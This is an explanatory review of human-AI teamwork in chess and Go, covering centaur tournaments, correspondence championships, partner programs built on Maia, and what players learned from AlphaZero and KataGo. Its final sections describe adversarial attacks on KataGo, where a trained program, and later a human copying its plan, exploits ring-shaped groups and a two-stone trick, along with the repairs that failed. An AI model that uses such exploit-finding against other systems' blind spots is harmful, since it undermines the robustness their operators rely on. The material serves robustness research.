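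The engine's own rating did not predict results either, but free and cheap programs had made top engines available to everyone, so there was little difference in strength to measure. The finding therefore doesn't show that a weak engine would have done just as well.

A player's earlier record in the same format did predict results. An increase of one standard deviation in past centaur performance raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points (coefficient 0.0216, *p* = 0.0001). In engine tournaments, past performance was associated with fewer losses (−0.4232, *p* = 0.04), but this effect was not statistically significant in the smaller sample of 74 games with known engine ratings. Centaur skill had no clear relationship with chess skill, and in engine tournaments the relationship was, if anything, negative (*p* = 0.06). Krakowski and colleagues also found the backgrounds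 of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1994.

The best chess players did not avoid centaur games at first. In 2005 the average rating was 2462 in centaur games and 2487 in conventional ones. The gap widened later, which the researchers take as a sign that strong players left once their skill stopped giving them an advantage. Such selection could explain some of the findings, but they also hold for the years 2005 to 2008 alone.

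So the study supports Kasparov's view that skill at chess was not what made someone a good centaur. It doesn't show whether centaurs beat engines, because it compares teams only with other teams. A player who almost never overruled the engine could have an excellent record without improving on the engine's play. Better hardware could also produce consistent differences between players, since the model doesn't account for it.

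### Engines catch up with the teams

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess as a model for future work, and others struggled to see any major advantage of centaurs over engines alone. From 2014 organisers held official engine-only tournaments. The most direct comparison came in 2017, when centaurs and engines competed for $20,000 in the Ultimate Challenge on the server Infinity Chess. An engine called Zor finished first, and the best centaur came third.

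That year Kasparov said he was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the strongest machine. Neither this tournament nor the 2005 victory can settle the question, and Zor may have had better software or hardware than its rivals. But a centaur can always play the moves its best engine recommends, so if people were still adding a lot, the leading teams should have finished ahead of an unaided engine.

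### The 32nd world championship

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance of improving on an engine's play, because they have weeks to investigate a position. In the world championship final of 1965–68, before useful engines existed, Hans Berliner won 12 games, lost none and, according to the magazine Chess Mail, drew four. He finished three points ahead of the field.

The 32nd final began in June 2020 with 17 players, each of whom played 16 games. Edwards ran two servers that evaluated nearly 100 million positions a second, often for five days or more on a single move. He won the title in October 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. He writes in his journal paper that one of the wins was due to a clerical error. In the forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, CornfedForever suggests that Edwards's opponent, Miroslav Michálek, entered the wrong king move at move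 31. The other win was against Steffen Bock, who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, many in satisfactory positions, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

The clerical error decided the title. Edwards and three others finished on 9 points, so the organisers used a tie-break that adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those he drew with. Edwards scored 68.25 and the others 68. All four had beaten Bock, so the difference came from their other win. Edwards beat Michálek, who finished with 8 points, while the players the others beat finished with 7½. Beating an opponent instead of drawing with him adds half his score to the tie-break, so that half-point difference gave Edwards his quarter-point lead.

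The other results were just as even. *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a tally on the website Chess.com, lists 119 draws in 136 games. Bock lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Excluding his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97%. The Spectator counts only one ordinary decisive game among those 120, Sergey Osipov's win against Thomas Schwetlick. The crosstable in Edwards's account shows two more: Michel Lecroq's win against Schwetlick and Horácio Neto's against Francisco Pessoa.

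In the next final, the 33rd, no player won a game through play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that it ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten people shared the title.

### Does the human still add anything?

Results like these don't give much support to either side of this question. If chess is a draw with good play, as most experts believe, then once both sides play well enough, further improvement no longer changes the score. The game is drawn whether the human finds a better move than the engine's or replaces it with a slightly worse one that still holds the draw.

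Suppose a player who adds their own ideas to an engine's wins one game in 50 and draws the rest against an opponent who only copies an engine. The player's expected score is 0.51 per game, an advantage of about 7 Elo points. In a 16-game final, this player would draw every game 72% of the time ($0.98^{16}$), and their results would then be indistinguishable from the copier's. A 95% chance of seeing even one win would require about 150 games, or more than nine finals, each of which takes over two years.

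Edwards argues that people still matter. His main evidence is his 119-move game against Osipov in the 32nd final. He wanted to force Black to advance a particular pawn, after which he believed he could win. The engine gave more than a dozen moves the same value and could not find the plan. Under the 50-move rule, a player can claim a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so Edwards had to complete each stage within that limit. By his count, it took 37 moves to make Black advance the pawn one square. The next square would have taken more than 50, so he tried something else, and the game ended in a draw. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying to win it.

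The game shows that a person can have a plan where an engine's evaluations give no guidance, but not that the plan was worth any points. Some of Edwards's other evidence favours the machines. He notes that Russian players finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly because sanctions had cut off their access to powerful computers. He also treats the persistence of draws as a sign of how well people defend with engines, but two engines defending without people would produce the same draws. In the journal paper he is less optimistic, writing that engines based on neural networks have changed everything and that slow manoeuvring in locked positions may be the main hope people have left. The games he clearly won through research date from before these engines became common.

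Members of the computer-chess forum TalkChess hold that people now mostly do harm when they play with engines. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), Peter Berger argues that, apart from clerical errors and deaths, the human is always to blame for a loss, because people try unusual openings, give the computer too little time or lose interest. A highly ranked player he knows expects never to lose another game. In the same thread, Uri Blass points to a loss by Olita Rause, then the top-rated active player on the ICCF's list. She chose a knight move where the engine Stockfish recommended a bishop move, and by his analysis her move lost the game. Blass also found a qualifying group in which every game was drawn and all the players advanced.

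This case is incomplete too. The forum members explain losses to engine-assisted opponents, but they haven't counted the games in which a person avoided a bad line that the engine preferred, because those games end in draws and nobody examines them. On the available evidence, people could win correspondence games through their own research until at least 2017. Since then, any gain has been too small to show in the results of finals.

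A better test would start games from risky, unbalanced positions, which produce more decisive results. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs, already does this. Each correspondence player would play an unaided engine twice from every starting position, once with each colour, and both sides would have the same software, hardware and time. If the players scored more than half the points, they would be adding something to the engine's play. Correspondence players also have an interest in making decisive games more common. At its 2023 congress, the ICCF considered a new tie-breaker to encourage more competitive play.

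### Chess as a forecast for other work

People have drawn opposite lessons from this history. In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, spoke of "centaur warfighting", meaning people and machines fighting as a team. Krakowski and colleagues expect companies to gain an advantage from employees who are good at working with AI, as centaur players did. Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to come under pressure within a decade.

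In 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, compared software engineering to chess, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*. He said that 15 to 20 years ago, a person checking an AI's moves could beat either an AI or a person playing alone, but that AI no longer needs the help. He believes software is now in its own centaur phase. Demand for engineers may even rise during it, he said, "but the period may be very brief".

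Amodei's dates match the years of the big freestyle tournaments. The sequence is also plausible, although the claim that teams used to beat engines rests on a handful of events with few fair comparisons. Chess offers little guidance on how long the phase lasts. Twenty years passed between Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov and the tournament that Zor won, but when the phase ends depends on the time limit. Correspondence players, with days for each move, could plausibly improve on engines for longer than freestyle players with an hour or so for the whole game. Amodei expects a short phase because he expects AI to improve quickly, and that expectation needs evidence from software.

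Chess differs from software work in two ways that limit the comparison. In chess the rules fix the goal, and once a position is a draw, better play gains nothing. A program can always be faster, safer or closer to what its users need, and somebody has to decide which of these matters. A small human contribution could therefore stay valuable for longer in software than in chess, unless AI also becomes better at those decisions. The second difference, which Krakowski and colleagues point out, is that chess players could go back to tournaments without engines, where their old skill still won games. Workers are worse off in this respect, because a firm that refuses to use better machines has competitors who will use them.

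Chess experts lost their advantage while centaur teams were still thriving, and people with other skills won the tournaments. Even a long period of human-AI teamwork in a profession might therefore do little for the people who practise it now.

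## Chess programs built to work with weaker partners

A chess engine chooses its move assuming that it will also choose the next one. That assumption fails in a team where a weaker partner may have to continue the game. Suppose the engine can play move A or move B. After A, the team's chance of winning is 80% if the engine also plays the team's next move, but only 40% if the partner does. After B, the chances are 70% and 60%. An engine playing alone should choose A. If a coin toss decides who plays the team's next move, the average chance of winning is 60% after A and 65% after B, so the team should prefer B.

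Players meet a version of this problem when they take advice from an engine. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, note that people often adopt a recommended move and then find that they cannot follow it up. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, put numbers on the difficulty. In his model, the probability that a player finds the best move is

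$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

where Δ is the gap between the best move and the second best, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ describes how small a gap the player can notice. He sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the best move is always half a pawn better than the next (Δ = 50), an expert finds it 99% of the time and a beginner 62%. To follow a line of eight half-moves, a player has to find the best move for both sides at every step. The expert manages this 95% of the time and the beginner only 2%. Barthelemy applied the model to 100 games from the 2023 world rapid championship. The engine's best lines were hard for beginners and intermediate players in most kinds of position, and hard for experts mainly when the position was about equal. He took the thresholds from earlier research and did not test anyone on these positions.

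### Maia, a stand-in for human players

Comparing partner programs takes thousands of games, more than most researchers can ask people to play. Instead, they use Maia, a neural network that predicts which move a person of a given rating will choose. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced Maia in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* after finding that weakened engines make poor substitutes for people. They limited Stockfish to 15 different search depths and compared its moves with those of human players. The strongest versions predicted human moves best at almost every skill level, including fairly weak players. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matched more human moves, but its accuracy hardly changed with the players' skill, so no version resembled players of a particular level.

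Maia uses the same type of network as Leela but was trained on games between people on the website Lichess. It does no search, and its network simply assigns a probability to each move in a position. The original Maia has nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each best predicts the moves of players rated close to those it was trained on.

Later models are more accurate. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2, which replaced the nine networks with a single one that covers 11 rating categories. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues compared several models on 884,049 positions from blitz games. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a larger model called Allie 55.9% and their own Maia-3 57.1%. No model can reach 100%, because the same amateur may play different moves in the same position (*Learning to Imitate with Less*, 2025).

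Maia-type models' lack of search matters when predicting the moves of elite players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a model access to Stockfish's evaluations of the moves that Maia-3 considered likely. This raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1% to 66.1% for blitz players rated above 3000 on Lichess, but made almost no difference for those rated between 2500 and 2800. Maia-type models are therefore probably better stand-ins for club players than for the very best, who seem to calculate more.

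Maia can also pass for a person. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 chess players play eight short games each without knowing whether the opponent was a person, Maia, a weakened Stockfish or full-strength Stockfish. The players often took Maia for a human, but relatively often found the weakened Stockfish's moves strange. The test used only one human opponent, and it examined how Maia plays against people, whereas a good partner also has to respond to what its teammate is trying to do.

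### A better partner that plays worse chess

Hamade and colleagues used Maia to test whether a program could be a better partner than Leela. They devised two team formats. In the tag team, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners may not consult. In hand and brain, which people also play for fun, one partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other (the hand) chooses a move with that type of piece. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks inferior moves that suit his partner better.

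The weak partner in both formats was Maia 1100, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The standard strong partner was a version of Leela that plays at about 3050 Elo. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to it:

- TREE adds a search to Maia's own network. It looks ahead through moves that Maia is likely to play and evaluates positions as Maia does.
- EXP calculates expected results directly. In the tag team it simulates the four ways in which the next two coin tosses could fall and chooses the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain it averages over the moves that Maia might play with each type of piece.
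- ATT is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each alternative was then paired with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia, so the two teams differed only in the strong partner. Scores are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREE | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
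| EXP | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| ATT | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 or 4.5 |
| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

ATT has two scores in ordinary chess because each format had its own version, and the hand-and-brain version scored lower. EXP's score comes from its tag-team version because its hand-and-brain version only names pieces. The paper's tables differ by up to 1.5 points on EXP's and ATT's hand-and-brain scores, but all three alternatives beat Leela in both formats. TREE is the most striking case because it loses almost every ordinary game to Leela but is still the better partner. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, since the second Maia lost heavily.

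These results do not show synergy, because a team that lets Maia 1100 make half its moves would almost certainly lose to Leela playing alone. The formats require the weaker partner to take part, and the experiment measures which strong partner does best under that requirement. Hamade and colleagues compare the tag team to a self-driving car that may have to hand over to its driver at any moment.

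### Helping a partner or trapping an opponent

A strong partner can raise its team's score by making the next moves easier for its own Maia or harder for the opposing one. In the tag team, each of EXP's own moves lowered its team's winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the Maia on EXP's team lost 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. EXP's moves were thus 0.21 points worse than Leela's on average, but its Maia's moves were 0.84 points better than those of the opposing Maia, a copy of the same weak player.

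To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues built one version of EXP that tried only to induce errors in the opposing Maia and another that tried only to help its own. The first scored 62.5% and the second 57.0%. Inducing errors was more effective, but it works only if the other side also has a weak player. The 57% result is more relevant to a doctor or programmer who works with a machine and has no opponent.

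Hand and brain shows the same pattern. Of the three brains, only EXP led its hand to play better moves on average than Maia would have played unaided, and the gain was just 0.3 points of winning probability per move. TREE made its hand's moves 0.2 points worse on average but still scored highest, apparently because those moves led the opposing team into larger errors. When TREE got its hand to play the move it had selected instead of moving another piece, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their reply, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same.

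Naming the piece also helps only a little. Maia playing without a brain still scored 40% against the team of Leela as brain and Maia as hand. By the Elo formula, a brain of superhuman strength therefore adds only about 70 rating points to an 1100-level hand.

The gains depend on matching the program to its partner. With Maia 1900 as the weak partner, the TREE built for Maia 1100 fell from 56.5% to 41.5% in the tag team, and the ATT built for Maia 1100 fell to 37.5% in hand and brain. Programs built for Maia 1900 worked better with unfamiliar partners, and they beat Leela in every case when paired with Maia 1100. Hamade and colleagues suggest that a program built for a very weak player takes more risks to exploit errors, which backfires when the players are good enough to avoid those errors.

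EXP also played with 23 models that each imitate one particular person on Lichess, using only a general Maia of similar rating to predict their moves. Its median score was 53.3%, well below its 66.5% with the partner it was built for, though 18 of the 23 results were clearly above 50%. With a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100, EXP scored 44%, while a version built for that Stockfish scored 55%. A compatible program therefore needs to account for which mistakes its partner makes, as well as how strong the partner is.

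### A manager that chooses whose move to play

A team can also add a rule that decides whose move to play, leaving the strong partner unchanged. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) studied this in *Modeling the Centaur*, using Maia 1900 and a Leela network, neither of which searched ahead. When the two recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them, which is a form of deferral repeated throughout a game.

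Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, once as White and once as Black from each of 500 opening positions. In the main experiment, the researchers chose a Leela network that was slightly weaker than Maia and limited Stockfish to a very shallow search.

| Player or manager | Score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.478 |
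| Expert manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Learned manager | 0.544 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 |

All four managers achieved synergy, since their teams outscored Maia, the stronger member, playing alone. The team that chose at random scored between its two members, so it did not achieve synergy.

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which chose whichever of the two recommended moves it rated higher. Deeper searches improved the team very little, even though at the greatest depth this Stockfish would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the expert judging each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It may therefore choose a move that is excellent with perfect follow-up, even though Maia and Leela have to continue from there, a mistake that engines can also make as partners.

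The learned manager started with no knowledge of chess. In training, whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers played out the game once from each recommended move, with the current version of the manager making the later choices between them. From the results of many such cases, over several rounds, the manager learned which member to follow in a given position. It saw only the position, not the two recommended moves. It beat the expert because it had learned how this particular team would play afterward.

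A person would struggle to turn the learned manager's choices into a rule of thumb. The researchers compared the positions in which it preferred Maia with those in which it preferred Leela, using features such as the number of pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. No single feature separated the two groups well. A large network that used only these features still achieved synergy, with a score of 0.47, but a simple weighted sum of them chose the same member every time.

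The learned manager attended more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, though it was not given the rules for how pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a human who manages such a team probably needs some knowledge of chess. Krakowski and colleagues found that chess ratings barely predict success in centaur games, which is consistent with this conclusion because everyone in their sample played chess.

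### How much could a perfect manager gain?

The oracle estimates the team's potential. Each time the members disagree, it plays out both recommended moves to the end of the game, with the stronger member making the team's later moves against the actual opponent, and picks the one with the better result. A perfect manager would examine every possible sequence of later choices and could score higher, so the team's upper limit is at least 0.799.

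No manager could use this method in a real game, because it requires knowing how the opponent will reply. That knowledge also makes the score hard to interpret, because a manager who can foresee the replies can benefit from almost any second opinion, humanlike or not. Pairing Leela with another engine of Maia's strength would show how much of the gain depends on Maia's human style, but Shoresh and Loewenstein report no such comparison.

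They also tested teams in which one partner was much stronger. They paired Maia 1900 with three increasingly strong Leela networks, and each team played a Stockfish about as strong as its Leela. With the smallest gap between partners, both the expert and the learned manager outperformed Leela alone, and this time the expert did better than the learned manager. With the two larger gaps, only the oracle achieved synergy, and it did so by a considerable margin.

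The oracle rarely followed the weaker member, which suggests that most of its value comes from a few important decisions. These decisions are hard for a manager to learn because it has so few examples of them. So a player can have something to contribute to a much stronger machine even when there is no usable way to identify when to follow the player.

### Hand and brain with real people

No person played in either set of experiments, so all the results for the compatible partners and the managers come from Maia or a model of the same kind. Unlike a person, Maia does not learn during a game, lose patience or stop trusting its partner. The experiments therefore don't show that TREE, EXP or ATT would help a person more than Leela does, or that a manager could learn a real player's strengths. The learned manager needed the results of many games played out twice from the same position. No person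 could play that many, so the manager would first have to learn from a model of the player.

Hamade and colleagues left tests with people to future work. One such test could give two equally strong players different brains, TREE for one and Leela for the other, without telling them which is which, and have them swap brains regularly. If TREE's team scored 60%, as it did with Maia, about 100 games would put the result two standard errors above an even score.

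Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, did study real people playing hand and brain, but they wanted to know when players change roles and whether eye movements could predict it. They recruited 21 members of a chess club with ratings from 400 to 2200. Each played one full game with a Maia model set at a 1500 rating and chose before every move whether to be the hand or the brain. The players knew that their partner was an AI but not how strong it was.

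The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four. This record is weak evidence of the partnership's value, because each opponent was a program rated close to the participant, regardless of the team's strength. For example, a player rated 400 had a partner about 1,100 points stronger than the opponent. The participants played no comparison games alone or with another engine, so the study cannot measure augmentation or synergy.

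Participants changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. After a change, the team's next move was about 29% worse on the engine's measure of error. Changing roles may have disrupted participants' thinking, or they may have changed when they were already unsure what to do. The sample is also small enough that findings may shift as it grows. When the same project had eight participants, Yang reported in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* that players changed roles more often in complex positions. With 21 participants, Nargund and colleagues found no significant difference in how critical the position was before a change.

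The participants did not feel part of a team, although Maia plays more like a person than other engines do. On scales from 0 to 6, they gave their partner an average of 3.0 for trust and 2.4 for cohesion. In interviews, several said they had to guess what it intended from the piece it named. One wondered whether an odd choice had a deeper reason. Another became convinced that the program was playing badly on purpose and began to choose roles that limited the damage it could do.

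Maia makes no such guesses when it plays as the hand, so the simulations leave out their effect on the team. That effect could be large for a brain like TREE, whose choices sometimes make its own hand's move worse to create difficulties for the opponents. A human hand who sees only the worse move might reasonably conclude that the brain is a poor player.

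## What players learned from superhuman programs, and the errors they found in them

Players who study a strong program between games and then play alone gain only as much of its skill as they can absorb. By studying the program closely, players can also find mistakes it makes that aren't apparent from its record of wins.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe how they found the new ideas in AlphaZero that they taught to four grandmasters.

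AlphaZero's network converts a position into long lists of numbers, called activations, with one list for each layer. The researchers assumed that an idea such as "gain space" corresponds to a direction among these numbers. The further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more of the idea it contains. To find a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had examined and rejected. Whatever idea explains the preference should be more present along the preferred line. They therefore looked for the simplest non-zero vector *v*, with as few entries other than zero as possible, for which

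$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and of a rejected line, respectively. For ideas about preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that the ideas would be ones AlphaZero had learned late in training.

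Many of these directions were useless because they fitted a single position or restated something familiar. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each one could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions typical of the idea, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the directions. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept a direction only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions. Ideas that pass this filter seldom appear in human games, though some grandmasters may still know them.

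The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each was tested on three or four ideas, solving four puzzles per idea, then seeing AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then solving new puzzles on the same ideas. In one puzzle, one of them developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, and a later queen sacrifice works only because of it. This player found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles on that idea and two out of four afterwards.

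Schut and colleagues published the scores as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, the last by one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24, a difference of a little over two standard errors if the puzzles are independent. But the paper describes no control group, so the new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves without learning the particular ideas. Schut and colleagues checked for the second possibility with the networks, by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions in the same way.

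The experiment also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Some players mentioned that move in their comments on the new puzzles but chose another, and were marked wrong. So the experiment makes it plausible that elite players can learn new ideas from a network's internals, but it doesn't show that they win more games as a result.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling the last empty point next to it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by the end of 2017 there were other superhuman programs.

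In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied changes in professional Go play using more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it would have chosen in the same position. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gives a 52% chance where KataGo's would give 55% scores 97. A game's novelty is 60 minus the number of the first move at which its sequence of moves no longer matches any earlier game in the data, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

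The quality of Go players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty had been slowly declining, because each year's games leave fewer sequences untried, but it jumped at about the same time. The two changes were connected. After AlphaGo, the moves that first departed from known sequences improved by an average of 1.11 percentage points of winning probability, and all other moves by 0.60. Those departures had been 0.61 points worse than players' other moves before AlphaGo, but were only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

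Shin and colleagues tested whether players had produced these results by memorising the engine's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality still rose when the researchers left those moves out. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games are already unique by move 21 and players cannot memorise answers to positions they have never seen. It rose even for replies to moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record and dated them just before AlphaGo, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new. The trend in novelty hardly changed.

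These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. They don't prove that novelty caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and a player who adopts KataGo's general style scores higher even where that style is no better. Still, a sudden rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain without the programs.

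### Who gains from engine feedback

Shin and colleagues did not track which professionals had trained with a program. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024, revised 2026) uses records of individual players' AI use, though for ordinary players rather than professionals. On Lichess, anyone can ask Stockfish to rate each move in a finished game and show better ones. The site shows whether someone has analysed a game, but not who. Riedl and Bogert therefore used games against programs, where whoever requested the analysis was almost certainly the human player. They had 403,010 such games by 52,251 people, and included at most the first 50 games of each person.

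Players asked for feedback on 15% of games. They were about twice as likely to ask after a win as after a loss (21% against 11%), although stronger players were more willing to look at their losses. On a scale from 0 to 100, each earlier analysis of a loss was associated with later accuracy 0.05 points higher, and each analysis of a win with later accuracy 0.05 points lower.

Players who are temporarily more motivated may both analyse more losses and practise more, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of feedback. Riedl and Bogert therefore predicted requests for feedback from circumstances they took to be independent of such changes in motivation. These included whether the player had ever used the feature before and how many games other people analysed that day, which depends partly on whether the service was working properly. They treated the part of each request that these circumstances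 could not explain as a sign of motivation and added it to their model of accuracy. With this adjustment, the effect of feedback on accuracy was zero for both wins and losses.

The estimate of zero effect is less certain than it looks. People discover the feature by choosing to use it, so earlier use may reflect motivation. Fifty games is also a short time to improve, and the data include no measure of how carefully anyone read the feedback. The study is good evidence that raw comparisons between users and non-users are unreliable, but weaker evidence that a player who works hard at the feedback learns nothing from it.

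Riedl and Bogert also conclude that the feature widens the gap between strong and weak players. Each analysis was associated with a gain of 0.037 points for the stronger half and 0.021 for the weaker half. These figures are not corrected for motivation, so they describe how the gap develops when people choose whether to use the feature, and the gap might have grown without it.

Finally, they compared the variety of openings in the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the site. After the 24 updates that mentioned analysis in their release notes, variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations (*p* = 0.043), and after the other 18 it rose by 0.19. With 30-day windows, the fall was 0.27. This is compatible with the rise in novelty among Go professionals, because the two studies measured different things. If all players abandon the old openings for the same few new ones, novelty compared with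 the past goes up while variety on any given day goes down.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and its strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move, counted in "visits". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. An attacker that always lost would learn slowly, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as its results improved.

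The first attack exploited the way Go games end. A game is over when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, even hopelessly weak stones count if they are still on the board. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without removing them, and the attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Because this result could be dismissed as a quirk of the scoring, Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing early. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, and they trained a new one.

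The new attacker found a flaw in the way KataGo evaluates groups. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

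Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to the attacker. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, it lost 97% of 1,000 games. More search helped, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting at which a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

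The attacker is otherwise a poor player. KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo gives each player a single number, so no set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then used the pattern without any help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, a separate Go program, at 100,000 visits each. The attacking program won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, probably because it still based its moves on KataGo's likely replies. Pelrine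 had instead learned a plan, which other players have since used against several more programs.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began running a small share of its training games (0.08%) from positions with a partly formed ring. By May 2023 the original attacker won fewer than one game in 50 against the new network, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

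In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested attackers against later versions of KataGo. They also tried a more thorough repair of their own, with nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against each repair.

| Repaired version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
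|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Positions from both attacks added, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

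In the two-stone gift, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group that the attacker had seemed to lose survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

Each repair worked against the attacks used in training. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers. It was still vulnerable to variations, such as a ring of a different size or with different stones inside. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the network doesn't seem to apply what it learned from one to another.

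Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, which might explain why it misreads a ring that stretches across many of them. They trained a professional-strength Go program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat that too. They now suspect self-play. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which doesn't exploit the mistake.

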